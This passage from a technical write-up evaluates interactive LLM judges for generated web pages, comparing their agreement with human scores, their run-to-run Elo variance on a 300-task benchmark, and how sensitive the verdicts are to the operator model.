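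A developer can also run the judge on local hardware. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B locally, using four GPUs for the judge and four for the policy. Training took about 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7 GPU-hours plus API fees when GPT-5.6 Terra was the judge.

The local judge was no less accurate in a small test. In this test, by Wang and colleagues, researchers tried out more than 70 pages and scored them without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how closely the judges' scores correlated with the researchers'.

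| Judge | Evidence | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Source code | 0.07 |
| Static judge with task-specific checklists | Source code and screenshots | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Interaction | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Interaction | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interaction | 0.84 |

The interactive judges' large lead is partly due to the test's design. The researchers scored pages with a simplified version of the interactive judge's own criteria, and the pages came from only ten prompts. The comparison among the three interactive judges is fairer because they all used the same criteria. It suggests that which model is used matters more than whether it runs locally.

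### How much the score changes between runs

A judge's score can change because the coding model writes a different page, the planner chooses different actions, or the judge model scores the same trace differently. The Qwen Team tested all three causes on QwenWebBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks. It repeated parts of the process five times for Claude Opus 4.7 and for an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max, and calculated an Elo rating each time. The median model has a rating of 1500.

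| What the team repeated | Claude: mean | Standard deviation | Range | Qwen: mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the pages, running them and scoring | 1523.1 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 1482.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Scoring the same traces | 1523.9 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 1486.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Planning, running and scoring the same pages | 1517.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 1483.2 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
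| The same, with the checklist given to the planner | 1532.1 | 11.1 | 30.4 | 1498.6 | 10.7 | 26.1 |

Claude's rating is about 40 points higher than Qwen's, so Claude should win about 56% of comparisons between them. If scoring were the only source of variation, the difference between one Claude rating and one Qwen rating would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A single pair of runs would then put the models in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. For two models only 10 points apart, this would happen about a quarter of the time.

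Fine-tuning on the interactive judge's picks raised Qwen3.7-Plus's rating by 36 points on this benchmark. If each rating has a standard deviation of about 10, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 14, so the gain is probably not due to chance.

Five runs per row are too few to measure the noise precisely. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a true value from about 6 to 29.

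The results also conflict with how the noise should add up. Repeating the whole process includes the variation from every stage, so if the stages vary independently,

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{writing}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{running}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{scoring}}^2.$$

The total should therefore be at least as large as the variation from scoring alone. For Qwen it was much smaller, 2.8 compared with 11.4. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that Claude's variation comes mainly from writing the pages and Qwen's from judging them. With so few runs, chance explains the difference between the two models at least as well.

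Giving the planner the checklist raised Claude's mean rating by 14.8 points and Qwen's by 15.4. Each gain is two to three times its standard error, and chance is a less likely explanation because both models gained.

But a higher rating does not show that the judge became more accurate. Elo ratings are relative, so they would have stayed about the same if every model's pages had gained equally from the new plans. The appendix with these results does not state whether the team regraded the rival models in the same way. If it did not, the two models may have gained only because the judge saw more of their working features than of their rivals'. The gap between Claude and Qwen was almost unchanged, at 34.1 points without the checklist and 33.5 with it. A better test would be whether the checklist improves the judge's agreement with human verdicts.

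The Qwen Team considers the ratings stable enough for the judge to serve as a training reward, but these figures do not establish that, because averaging over 300 tasks makes independent errors about 17 times smaller than on a single page. To measure the noise that a policy faces in training, the team would have to grade individual pages several times and compare the variation in each page's ratings with the rating differences between pages written for the same request.

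He and colleagues tested another source of variation, the model that operates the websites. They graded full websites built by three coding models with GLM-4.6V as the operator, and again with GPT-5-Mini.

| Coding model | Tests passed, GLM-4.6V as judge | Tests passed, GPT-5-Mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 19.1% |

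The order stayed the same, and no score moved by more than 2.1 points. He et al. give the agent a goal, a set of guided actions and a pass condition for each test. This probably helps, because they found that agents behave unpredictably when given vague instructions such as "test the login function". Verdicts on individual tests can still differ when the totals are similar. People who checked 250 of GLM-4.6V's verdicts disagreed with 32, or about 13%.
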